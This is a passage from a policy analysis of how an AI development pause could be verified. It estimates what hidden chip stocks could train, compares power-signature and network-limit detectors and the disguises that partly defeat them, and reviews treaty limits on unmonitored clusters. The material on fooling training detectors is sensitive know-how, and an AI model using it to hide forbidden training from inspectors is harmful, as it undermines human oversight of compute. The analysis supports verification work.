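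memory needed = number of weights × 16 bytes

For a trillion weights, this comes to 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 200 H100s. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 560. The chips also have to store intermediate results for the text they are processing. Developers can save memory by storing some of the numbers in fewer bits.

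These numbers have to be in the chips' own memory because the chips use them constantly. An H100 reads its own memory about 50 times faster than it fetches data from the rest of the server. The model that Lidin and colleagues trained needed about 1.16 terabytes of the roughly 1.4 terabytes that eight B200s have. The training method also needed a record of the changes it hadn't sent yet, so the software moved this record and the optimiser's averages in and out of the chips' memory as each phase required.

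Memory therefore sets a minimum size for a site. A site with 100 H100s can't hold a trillion-weight model for training in 32-bit numbers, however fast its links. One with 1,000 can hold up to five copies, and one with 10,000 can hold up to 50. For this reason, some proposed limits on unmonitored chips cover memory as well as speed.

A project could split one copy of the model across several sites, but the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results during every training step. Epoch AI notes that splitting a model this way gets easier as models grow, because making a model wider increases its computation faster than its communication. Pluralis has trained a model this way with 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as the model in the example.

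Running a finished model takes much less memory than training one, because it needs no gradients or optimizer averages. A trillion weights stored in 8 bits take up one terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s, though the text being processed needs some additional memory. A site too small for training could still generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning.

### Power and cooling

An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need nearly 130 megawatts before cooling and about 150 with cooling. A stock of 300,000 would need around 390 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 350 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis and 240 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, before their planned expansions. Thirty sites sharing the 390 megawatts equally would each draw 13, enough that power use would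 be one way searchers could find them.

Newer chips need less power for the same arithmetic. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and each chip is as fast as about 2.5 H100s. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 72 megawatts. An older A100 in its server draws about 0.8 kilowatts and runs at a third of an H100's speed, so the same compute would take about 250 megawatts.

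Blackwells offer this saving but are harder to cool. A rack that gives off 130 kilowatts of heat needs liquid cooling, which many older data centers don't have, while H100 servers can be cooled with air. A project with smuggled Blackwell racks might be unable to run them at full speed, or at all, until it has suitable pumps and pipes.

A training site needs equipment that can handle sudden swings in power use as well as high total demand. When a training run pauses or restarts, thousands of chips change their power use at the same moment. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1 405B, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Smaller sites have smaller swings, and sites that train at their own pace don't all swing at the same time.

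### How often things break

Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for nearly six years between interruptions. In conventional training, however, one failure stops every chip in the cluster. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that at the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour, and a cluster of a million would have one every three minutes.

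Developers deal with this by regularly saving a checkpoint of the model's state and restarting from the latest one. The time lost depends on how quickly they can restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar et al., 2026) reports that with 100,000 chips and a ten-minute recovery, only 44 percent of the time goes to useful training. The paper's method cuts the recovery to three minutes and raises the share to 80 percent. These figures imply a failure about every 18 minutes, somewhat more often than we would predict from Meta's earlier run.

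Scattered sites have an advantage here, because a failure at one doesn't have to stop the others. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, and measured how much of the chips' time went to useful work:

| Chips | One group | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

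The simulated failure rate is almost six times Meta's, so 150,000 simulated chips fail about as often as 860,000 real ones would at Meta's rate. But the simulation also assumes that a group can reorganise in tens of seconds, much faster than the recovery times that Salpekar and colleagues report. Even so, restarts would probably waste less time with 300,000 chips spread over 30 sites than with all of them at one site, which would partly make up for the compute lost by splitting training across sites.

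Most interruptions don't destroy a chip. Nobody seems to have published the rate at which AI chips fail permanently, so we have to estimate the loss over two years. At Meta's rate, there would be 0.35 interruptions per chip in that time. About half of Meta's interruptions came from the GPUs or their memory, which implies roughly one such fault for every six chips. If between a quarter and all of those faults were permanent, the project would lose 4 to 16 percent of its chips.

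Other parts fail too, and without a spare power supply or network card, a server with eight working chips may sit idle. Engineers can limit this loss by taking parts from broken servers to repair others. A loss of 5 to 20 percent by the end of two years seems reasonable. Microsoft's underwater trial implies a failure rate within that range, with under 8 percent of servers on land failing in two years. The average loss over the whole period would be about half the final loss, but the final training run comes near the end, when the most chips are missing.

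Losing the manufacturer's software support would matter less than losing its spare parts, because programs that already run on the chips would keep running without updates. But the project's engineers, who are already scarce, would have to spend time fixing bugs and adapting new training methods themselves.

### From nominal to usable compute

Nobody has measured all of these losses together, so the estimates in this table are partly judgement. Each row gives the remaining compute as a share of what the same chips would provide in one good data center.

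| Source of loss | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with too little memory, power or cooling to use | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Dead chips and restarts | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Waiting for slow links | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Learning lost by training apart | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| **Left for one run across many sites** | **22%** | **48%** | **81%** |

The low figure for slow links is based on INTELLECT-1 and the high figure on Covenant-72B. The penalty for training apart ranges from twofold, which the scaling laws suggest for 30 sites, to almost none, as in DeepMind's tests. The top row is the least certain, because it depends on which chips the project has and how well it prepared its sites. Multiplying the rows assumes that the losses are independent. A poorly equipped project would probably do badly on all of them at once, so the pessimistic column is more plausible than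 it looks.

A whole project loses a smaller share of its compute than a single training run spread across sites. The final run uses only a tenth to a quarter of a project's compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments and synthetic data, which can stay inside one site. That work avoids the losses from slow links and from training across separate sites, so in the middle case about 77 percent of its compute is usable. The whole project's usable share is about 70 percent, with a range from roughly 50 to 90 percent. Large test runs that don't fit at one site would lower that share somewhat.

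A hidden stock of 300,000 H100e would thus be equivalent to about 210,000 in a good data center, with a range of 150,000 to 270,000. A stock of 100,000 would be equivalent to about 70,000. A private group with a few thousand chips in one building would avoid the losses between sites but would be less likely to have good spares or engineers.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the time chips spend moving data starts to limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, even in the best data centers. Of the two targets, only the 5 × 10^28 FLOP run exceeds that threshold, so scattering the chips would probably reduce efficiency more for that run than for the 5 × 10^27 one. For the smaller run, the engineering losses would at most about double the number of chips the whole project needs, which is less than the uncertainty about how many chips could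 stay hidden.

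## Is misuse of permitted computers a larger danger than hidden chips?

A 90 percent cut would leave about 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e running lawfully. Diverting 5 percent of those to forbidden training would provide 100,000 H100e, equal to the low estimate of what a great power could hide. These chips would already have power, cooling, fast networks and staff. A 99 percent cut would leave 200,000 H100e running, and the same 5 percent would be only 10,000.

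| Share of permitted compute misused | After a 90% cut (H100e) | After a 99% cut (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 100% | 2 million | 200,000 |

The 5 percent is an assumption, and the real share would depend on how well inspectors could monitor the machines. Without working checks, all 2 million permitted chips would be open to misuse, 7 to 20 times the 100,000 to 300,000 chips that might stay hidden. Misuse is therefore the larger danger if a pause starts before the checks are ready, and hidden chips are the larger danger once the checks work.

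The table also treats all the permitted machines as available to one project. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied AI developers had on average under 2 million H100e each, so a proportional 90 percent cut would leave them with an average of under 200,000. Five percent of that is less than 10,000, and a developer with that average would have to misuse more than half of its machines to get 100,000. China as a whole had about 2 million H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of its compute. Its government could probably hide more than it could quietly misuse. If the American government could draw on half of the world's permitted machines, a 5 percent share would give it 50,000.

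### Running a model and training one

The permitted computers would mostly run existing models and do scientific and medical computing. Some training might also stay lawful. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals, the strictest proposal forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about what 90 H100s could do in a year, but allows smaller runs under monitoring. A hospital could still adapt a model to read its scans. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training and from running models.

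Running a model takes only a forward pass, in which the chips put data through the model to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradient, and an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses more energy for the same data. Power dips briefly during the update because the chips are mostly moving data. In a large cluster, power also rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients.

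Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because much of it consists of running the model to generate attempts at problems. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70, 85 or over 90 percent of each training step's time; it took 49 to 58 percent in the survey's own tests. A detector that looks for backward passes and updates would find neither during generation. Joshua Clymer, who built the satellite classifier, concluded that current prototypes for restricting machines to running models may not slow training much.

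### True and complete declarations

Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare what they run, including the model weights, data and code, using technology that keeps this information secret from rivals. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations are true and complete. They would also have to check that the declared work follows the rules, since an operator might accurately declare forbidden work and hope that nobody notices.

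It is harder for inspectors to check that an operator has declared all of its computing work than to check that the declared work took place. Suppose an operator says 10,000 chips are running a chatbot. Inspectors could confirm that the answers came from the declared model, but 9,500 chips might have been enough to produce them. To rule that out, inspectors need to know how efficiently the chips should have worked. If the operator achieves 37 percent utilization and inspectors accept 35 percent as normal, about 5 percent of the compute is unaccounted for. The figures analysts usually assume for well-run data centers differ by more than those two percentage points.

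Inspectors can test whether an operator's declarations are true by re-running some of the declared work. They pick random parts of a training run or random answers from a model, repeat the calculation on chips they trust, and compare the results. This requires separate clusters that both sides regard as secure, and nobody has a complete defense against records engineered to pass the test. Identical calculations can also give slightly different results on the same type of chip, so inspectors must allow for some mismatch. Even if every result matched, the test wouldn't detect work that the operator never declared.

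### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by measuring the chips' power use. Baker and colleagues list three signs of it: declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match those jobs. Precise accounting might take one sensor per chip. If every chip were an H100, that would be about 2 million sensors after a 90 percent cut and 200,000 after a 99 percent cut. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

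In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that software had recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. It added that nobody had systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a developer splits training across several cloud providers. Several groups have since tested disguised training.

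*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. It told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but only 43 to 87 percent in the hardest disguised cases. A cloud company could use it on its customers, who don't control the readings. But an operator who owns the machines could forge the readings, so inspectors would need tamper-proof hardware to rely on this method.

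A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four disguises, testing each on a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught three disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so 100,000 misused chips would do the work of 31,000 to 72,000.

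Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse approach. The monitor learned the pattern of a single chip's declared work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of training, disguised or not, and caught all 188 short episodes of training mixed in with declared work, typically within three seconds. The method relies on a recording that contains only declared work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can later miss training without any sign that it has failed.

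The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, monitors on 2 million chips would raise more than 200,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run should set off thousands of monitors together, but nobody has tested this on a large cluster. None of these three studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

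A power meter for a whole data center would need far less equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training even when that rhythm drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. With the most effective disguise they tried, 13 percent of runs still escaped detection after a day, but training needed 93 percent more compute, so 100,000 misused chips would do the work of about 52,000.

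These results are promising for detecting a data center used almost entirely for secret training, but not one that diverts 5 percent of its chips. In the simulation, the run to be detected took 90 percent of the power used for AI. Small training runs, which the simulation treated as normal background, shared another 5 percent, so a 5 percent diversion would be no larger than that background. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that where the rules permit some training, the rhythm alone can't show which run it belongs to or how large that run is. Batteries that smooth the power supply could also hide the rhythm, and a data center might have them for ordinary reasons. Inspectors would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

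### Limits on the network

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical by limiting how much data the machines can exchange. People who use a model mostly send and receive text, while chips that train a model together exchange far more data. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, a company that works on such verification, makes the strongest case for this approach. It proposes dividing a data center into groups of 72 chips, each group just large enough to run the biggest existing model. Each group would get a connection of 1 gigabit a second, or about 14 megabits a second per chip, nearly 30,000 times less than a chip has in an ordinary H100 data center. A router would also send requests to groups at random, so that groups couldn't easily pass intermediate results to each other.

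Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips. If that were right, 100,000 misused chips would be equivalent to fewer than 300 unrestricted chips. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI research tool, and the company had not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it. A limit of 10 gigabits would reduce the factor from 350 to 35.

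The more serious weakness is that a covert project doesn't need a model ten times larger. The brief puts today's largest model at about 6 trillion weights, so its figure of 350 is for a model of 60 trillion, which would take the memory of at least 36 groups to train. A model with a trillion weights needs about 16 terabytes of memory for training, slightly more than the 13.5 terabytes in one group. Lucid Computing accepts that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. It also focuses on pre-training, so it doesn't settle the problem with reinforcement learning. Strict network limits would probably make it very hard to pre-train a much larger model on permitted machines, but they might not prevent further training of an existing one.

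The limits would also restrict lawful work. Each group could only answer requests, and web searches and other tools would have to run elsewhere. This would particularly disrupt the work of researchers who fine-tune models or write their own code for the chips. Separate machines for science and medicine would avoid some of this disruption, but inspectors would have to monitor them in another way.

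Recording the traffic would be less restrictive but is further from ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic between a data center and the outside world so that inspectors can verify it later. The device is still a schematic design. According to Baker and colleagues, capturing all traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some networking hardware.

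### Inspectors and the off switch

Governments could inspect machines in person, interview staff and protect whistleblowers sooner than they could use most of these technologies. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and already proven in other fields, though their reliability would depend on how many people knew about the secret project and how loyal they were. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A project that diverts a small share of machines might involve far fewer people, especially if AI systems do much of the engineering.

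Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most detailed view, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current features could withstand a determined operator. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with new chips would cost $120 billion. Replacing only the 2 million permitted after a 90 percent cut would cost half as much, but the new chips would have to be made first.

Powering the chips off needs no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors switch off any chips whose work they can't verify and then keep checking that the chips stay off. As a last resort, the authorities could cut the power to a whole data center from a single point. Powering off the chips in every known data center would end the misuse of permitted machines there, but it would also stop all the lawful work that permitting some machines was meant to protect, and hidden chips would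 keep running.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard misuse as manageable and hidden capacity as the main weakness because inspectors can use this last resort on a known machine when monitoring fails, but can't shut down one they haven't found. They don't claim that today's monitoring is good enough. Their argument depends on governments being willing to order a shutdown. A government would be reluctant to switch off a data center over an odd sensor reading if millions of people relied on the models running there.

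### Comparing the two routes

| | Misused permitted chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scale after a 90% cut | 100,000 H100e if 5% are misused | 100,000–300,000 H100e for a great power |
| Scale after a 99% cut | 10,000 H100e if 5% are misused | 100,000–300,000 H100e, as before |
| Useful share of that compute | about 30–70% if disguised, more if not | about 50–90% |
| Readiness | already running | needs sites, power, cooling and staff |
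| Chance of discovery | known location, uncertain use | unknown location |
| Ending the breach | cut the power | find and enter every site |

Permitted machines are ready to use, so inspectors would need to discover misuse quickly. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100e would do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, more than the estimate for GPT-5's whole training run. A project using 10,000 H100e after a 99 percent cut would need about seven months for a run of that size. Quarterly inspections might catch the smaller project halfway through but would come too late to stop the larger one. Cutting the power also would not remove copies of the weights that the operator had already stored elsewhere.

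Inspectors have more options when they suspect misuse at a permitted site than when they suspect a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, and then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. A government that refused to cooperate would be doing so openly, at a known site. At a suspected hidden site, inspectors have to get inside just to learn whether it holds any chips, and even if they find some, the rest could be elsewhere.

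A company or a customer who rents chips would probably find misuse easier than building a secret data center, and the permitted machines could provide a private group with much more compute. A great power preparing for a long contest has better reason to hide chips, particularly if it expects strict monitoring or a 99 percent cut.

A government could also combine hidden chips with misused permitted ones. A two-year project one generation past the frontier might need 180,000 to 320,000 H100e if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, so 150,000 hidden H100e would fall short. Misusing another 50,000 would bring the nominal total to 200,000, though scattering the chips across sites and disguising the training would reduce how much of that the government could use. To account for such combinations, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half of the total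 that would count as a violation.

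## How small must the limit on unmonitored chips be?

Chips that can do AI work are found in gaming computers, university servers and small companies' offices, and inspectors couldn't check them all. Draft agreements therefore let owners keep groups of chips below a set size without reporting them or having them monitored. A higher limit spares private owners and saves inspectors work, but it leaves more compute unmonitored.

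With a limit of 10,000 H100e, inspectors would have to monitor perhaps 300 to 1,300 data centers, most of which they can recognize in satellite images. But a single unmonitored site just under that limit could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than the estimate for training GPT-5. A limit of 16 H100e would reduce that to about a six-hundredth as much, but inspectors couldn't find such small sites by satellite, because 16 H100s fit in two servers.

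### The limits in the drafts

Numerical limits were already in use in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on any single data center with a capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second and internal links of 100 gigabits a second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. That capacity equals about 101,000 H100e at 16-bit speed. The same analysis warned that developers might train frontier models across several sites without triggering the reporting rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

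Of the eight more recent proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four give numbers. The strictest is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre (2023), who has since revised it.

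| Draft | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | monitoring above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100e); ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
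| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | regulation above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e); ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The conversions use 16-bit speed. If negotiators meant 8-bit speed, the same limits would allow only half as many H100s.

Two entries are less clear than they look. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. Aguirre's speeds limit how fast a finished model may run, not how many chips an owner may keep together. An inspector would have to know what a cluster was doing to apply them, so they can't serve as a limit on unmonitored chips.

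Aguirre also counts compute more broadly. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, includes data preparation and fine-tuning in a model's training compute. It also counts compute from earlier AI models whose output went into the new one, going back until it reaches material that a person has significantly changed. A developer who trained on another model's answers would therefore have to count some of that model's compute too.

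A limit on cluster size determines which machines inspectors watch. It supports a limit on training compute if any cluster too small to be watched is also too slow to exceed the training limit. Miotti's numbers meet this condition well. At 35 percent utilisation, a cluster of 10^17 FLOP per second would need about nine years to do 10^25 FLOP, the point at which training needs a licence. The largest permitted cluster, at 10^19 FLOP per second, would take just as long to reach the outright ban at 10^27 FLOP.

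### What 16 H100s can do

Sixteen H100s at 35 percent utilisation do about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would need almost six years to reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, estimate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. These assumptions are the safer ones for setting a limit. Two years is the longest pause Buterin proposed.

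| H100s at one site | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7 months | 5.7 years | 57 years |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5 weeks | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 5 weeks | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 hours | 3 days | 5 weeks |

A draft that bans training at 10^24 FLOP can't leave clusters of 1,000 H100s unmonitored, because an owner could use one to break the ban in about a month.

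Even 16 H100s are enough to break the separate limit on post-training. The draft applies this limit to any further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of their weights are already public. Sixteen H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in seven months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's assumptions. They would probably take much longer to produce a useful improvement, since reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. A run like Xiaomi's, which would take 100 to 200 H100s a year, would take 16 of them six to twelve years, while a thousand could finish it in five to ten weeks.

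Scher and colleagues had other reasons for choosing 16. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a few old game consoles would not exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s also need at least a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft requires monitoring, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though the draft allows for a cut to 8 if 16 proves too high.

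A limit of 16 H100s looks much stricter than a short pause requires if each site trains alone. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly 2,900 years on 16 H100s and 46 years on 1,000. The case for such a low limit depends on what many sites could do together and on how much algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed for training.

### When small holdings add up

Limiting the number of unmonitored chips at each site doesn't limit the total number of unmonitored chips. Suppose that 1 percent of the world's 20 million H100e were in groups small enough to escape monitoring. That would be 200,000 H100e, within the range that a two-year project to go beyond the frontier might need if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Those chips would fill 12,500 sites of 16 H100e each, or 200 sites of 1,000 each. A lower limit would spread the same number of chips across more sites,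 making them harder to combine.

The MIRI draft already forbids combining unmonitored clusters. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over any network. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because it is slower than the links in AI data centers but faster than almost any home connection.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reported simulations suggesting that many small holdings of chips, each below the limit, could in principle train a frontier-scale model together. This could make the limit hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one holding might be unable to show that it was part of a larger operation.

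MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. Owners must now register any group of chips that exceeds either 16 H100e in speed or 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, which is what 16 H100s contain. The memory limit is stricter for chips that have more memory than an H100 at the same speed. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so an owner could keep only nine unregistered, instead of the sixteen that the speed limit allows.

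At 16 bytes per weight, a site with 1,280 gigabytes of memory can train a model of at most 80 billion weights, about the size of Covenant-72B. To train a trillion-weight model, the operator would have to split each copy across sites.

According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. These figures come from a blog post summarizing a forthcoming report, and the simulator behind them extrapolated from published experiments to sizes that nobody had tried. If the figures are roughly right, the extra sites matter more than the extra cost. A government that wanted a secret frontier model badly enough might pay double. But if it had an even chance of hiding all its original sites through the pause, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of hiding five times as many, assuming each site carried the same independent risk of discovery.

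As with larger sites, the risks might not be independent. MIRI also relies on other safeguards. Governments would account for most existing chips at the start, which would leave few to collect. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and the treaty would protect and reward anyone who reported them. Inspectors who visited one site might also find evidence that led to the rest.

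MIRI thinks these measures together make such a project highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for a company or a criminal group. A great power might keep one secret, but it would probably find a few dozen larger sites easier to staff and run.

Better records of small sales might do more than a lower limit. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100e, because they don't expect many unregistered chips to remain once the larger clusters are registered. They mention formal registration of all such chips as a stricter option. Registration would show when one buyer was making many small purchases, though experience with export controls suggests that some buyers would use intermediaries to hide their purchases.

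Limits built into individual chips have a similar weakness. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a large training run could be split into parts that each stay under the per-chip limit. They conclude that these limits would need to be combined with system-wide checks or limits on cluster size.

### Must the limit fall every year?

If training needs a third as much compute next year, the same number of unmonitored chips could do three times as much training. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit would have to fall as fast as the compute requirement to stay equally effective. The table uses the two rates assumed earlier for progress beyond the frontier.

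| Limit at the start (H100e) | Equivalent after two years at 1.5× | Equivalent after two years at 3× | Years until it reaches one H100 at 1.5× | Years until it reaches one H100 at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 44 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 110 | 17 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 23 | 8 |

For a pause of one or two years, negotiators could avoid repeated cuts to the limit by allowing for this progress from the start. If efficiency triples each year, 16 H100e will be able to do as much training at the end of a two-year pause as 144 could at the beginning. If 144 is a safe limit today, negotiators could therefore set the limit at 16 and keep it there for the full two years.

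But Scher and colleagues want their halt to last for decades if necessary. If their limit shrank 3× a year, it would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter for AI training. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They propose restricting research into better training methods, as well as into faster AI chips and training outside monitored facilities. They recognize that bans on research are usually a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits useful, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

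The training bans would also become less strict over time, as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match Kimi K2.5 with a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP after about 19 months. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, that would take more than four years. This matters little if the pause is meant only to stop anyone passing the frontier, but a limit meant to restrict how many developers have such abilities would have to be lowered over time.

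Someone then has to decide when to lower the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly and has the power to act quickly. They cite the European Commission, which can change the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. The panel could test models on a broad range of tasks and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. The limit would include a wide safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

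In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Monitored training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give the technical body some evidence of how fast methods were improving, though these runs could use only approved techniques. Neither arrangement would reveal what a covert project had discovered, so a panel that waited for evidence would tend to lower the limit late.

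Koopmanschap and Barten point out that lower limits are also harder to enforce, because many more people could afford enough chips to break them. Faster chips add to the difficulty. Sixteen H100e is only about six Blackwells, so one standard eight-chip Blackwell server would exceed the limit.

### Cost, privacy and enforcement

A limit of 16 H100e would affect universities, small companies and cloud providers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Some would have to move their chips into a monitored data center. Scher and colleagues don't think this is a great burden, because the owners could keep the chips and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. These arrangements would address much of the complaint about cost, but they wouldn't help owners who need the machines next to their own equipment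 or can't let sensitive data leave the building.

Military and intelligence agencies would object most strongly to inspectors. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may see this as unfair. This arrangement would also weaken the checks on governments, the owners best able to run a large covert project.

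Civil liberties are a more general concern, since the treaty would have governments keep lists of chips, examine training data and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control, and argue that superintelligence would carry a greater risk of tyranny because it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence could arrive soon. For everyone else, the better defence of the limit is that it leaves nearly all private individuals alone, though lowering the limit weakens this defence.

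Enforcement would be difficult from the first day. The draft gives countries 120 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e. Visiting 30,000 data centers in that time would take almost 900 teams, each making two visits a week. Most owners would presumably declare their chips without a visit, but inspectors would still have to look for those who didn't.

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could work in stages instead. They might deal with sites above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. But owners of smaller clusters would then have more time to hide them. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent for starting with what inspectors can detect. It left out underground tests because they were hard to verify.

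A limit can be useful even if it is too low for inspectors to reliably detect every violation. If the law allows 1,000 unmonitored chips, an inspector who finds 500 has to prove they were used for forbidden training. If it allows only 16, possessing those 500 is already a violation, however they were used.

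## Could a covert project build a frontier model within one to two years?

A covert project with 100,000 hidden H100e could probably match GPT-6 Astra within a one-year pause, if catching up still takes only a fraction of the compute the leader used. Building a model a generation beyond Astra from scratch would take several hundred thousand chips, two years and fast algorithmic progress. A project that already had Astra's weights could improve on it somewhat with far fewer chips. These conclusions combine several uncertain estimates. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed attempt to combine such estimates, but for a longer slowdown and a harder goal.

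### The AI Futures Project's model

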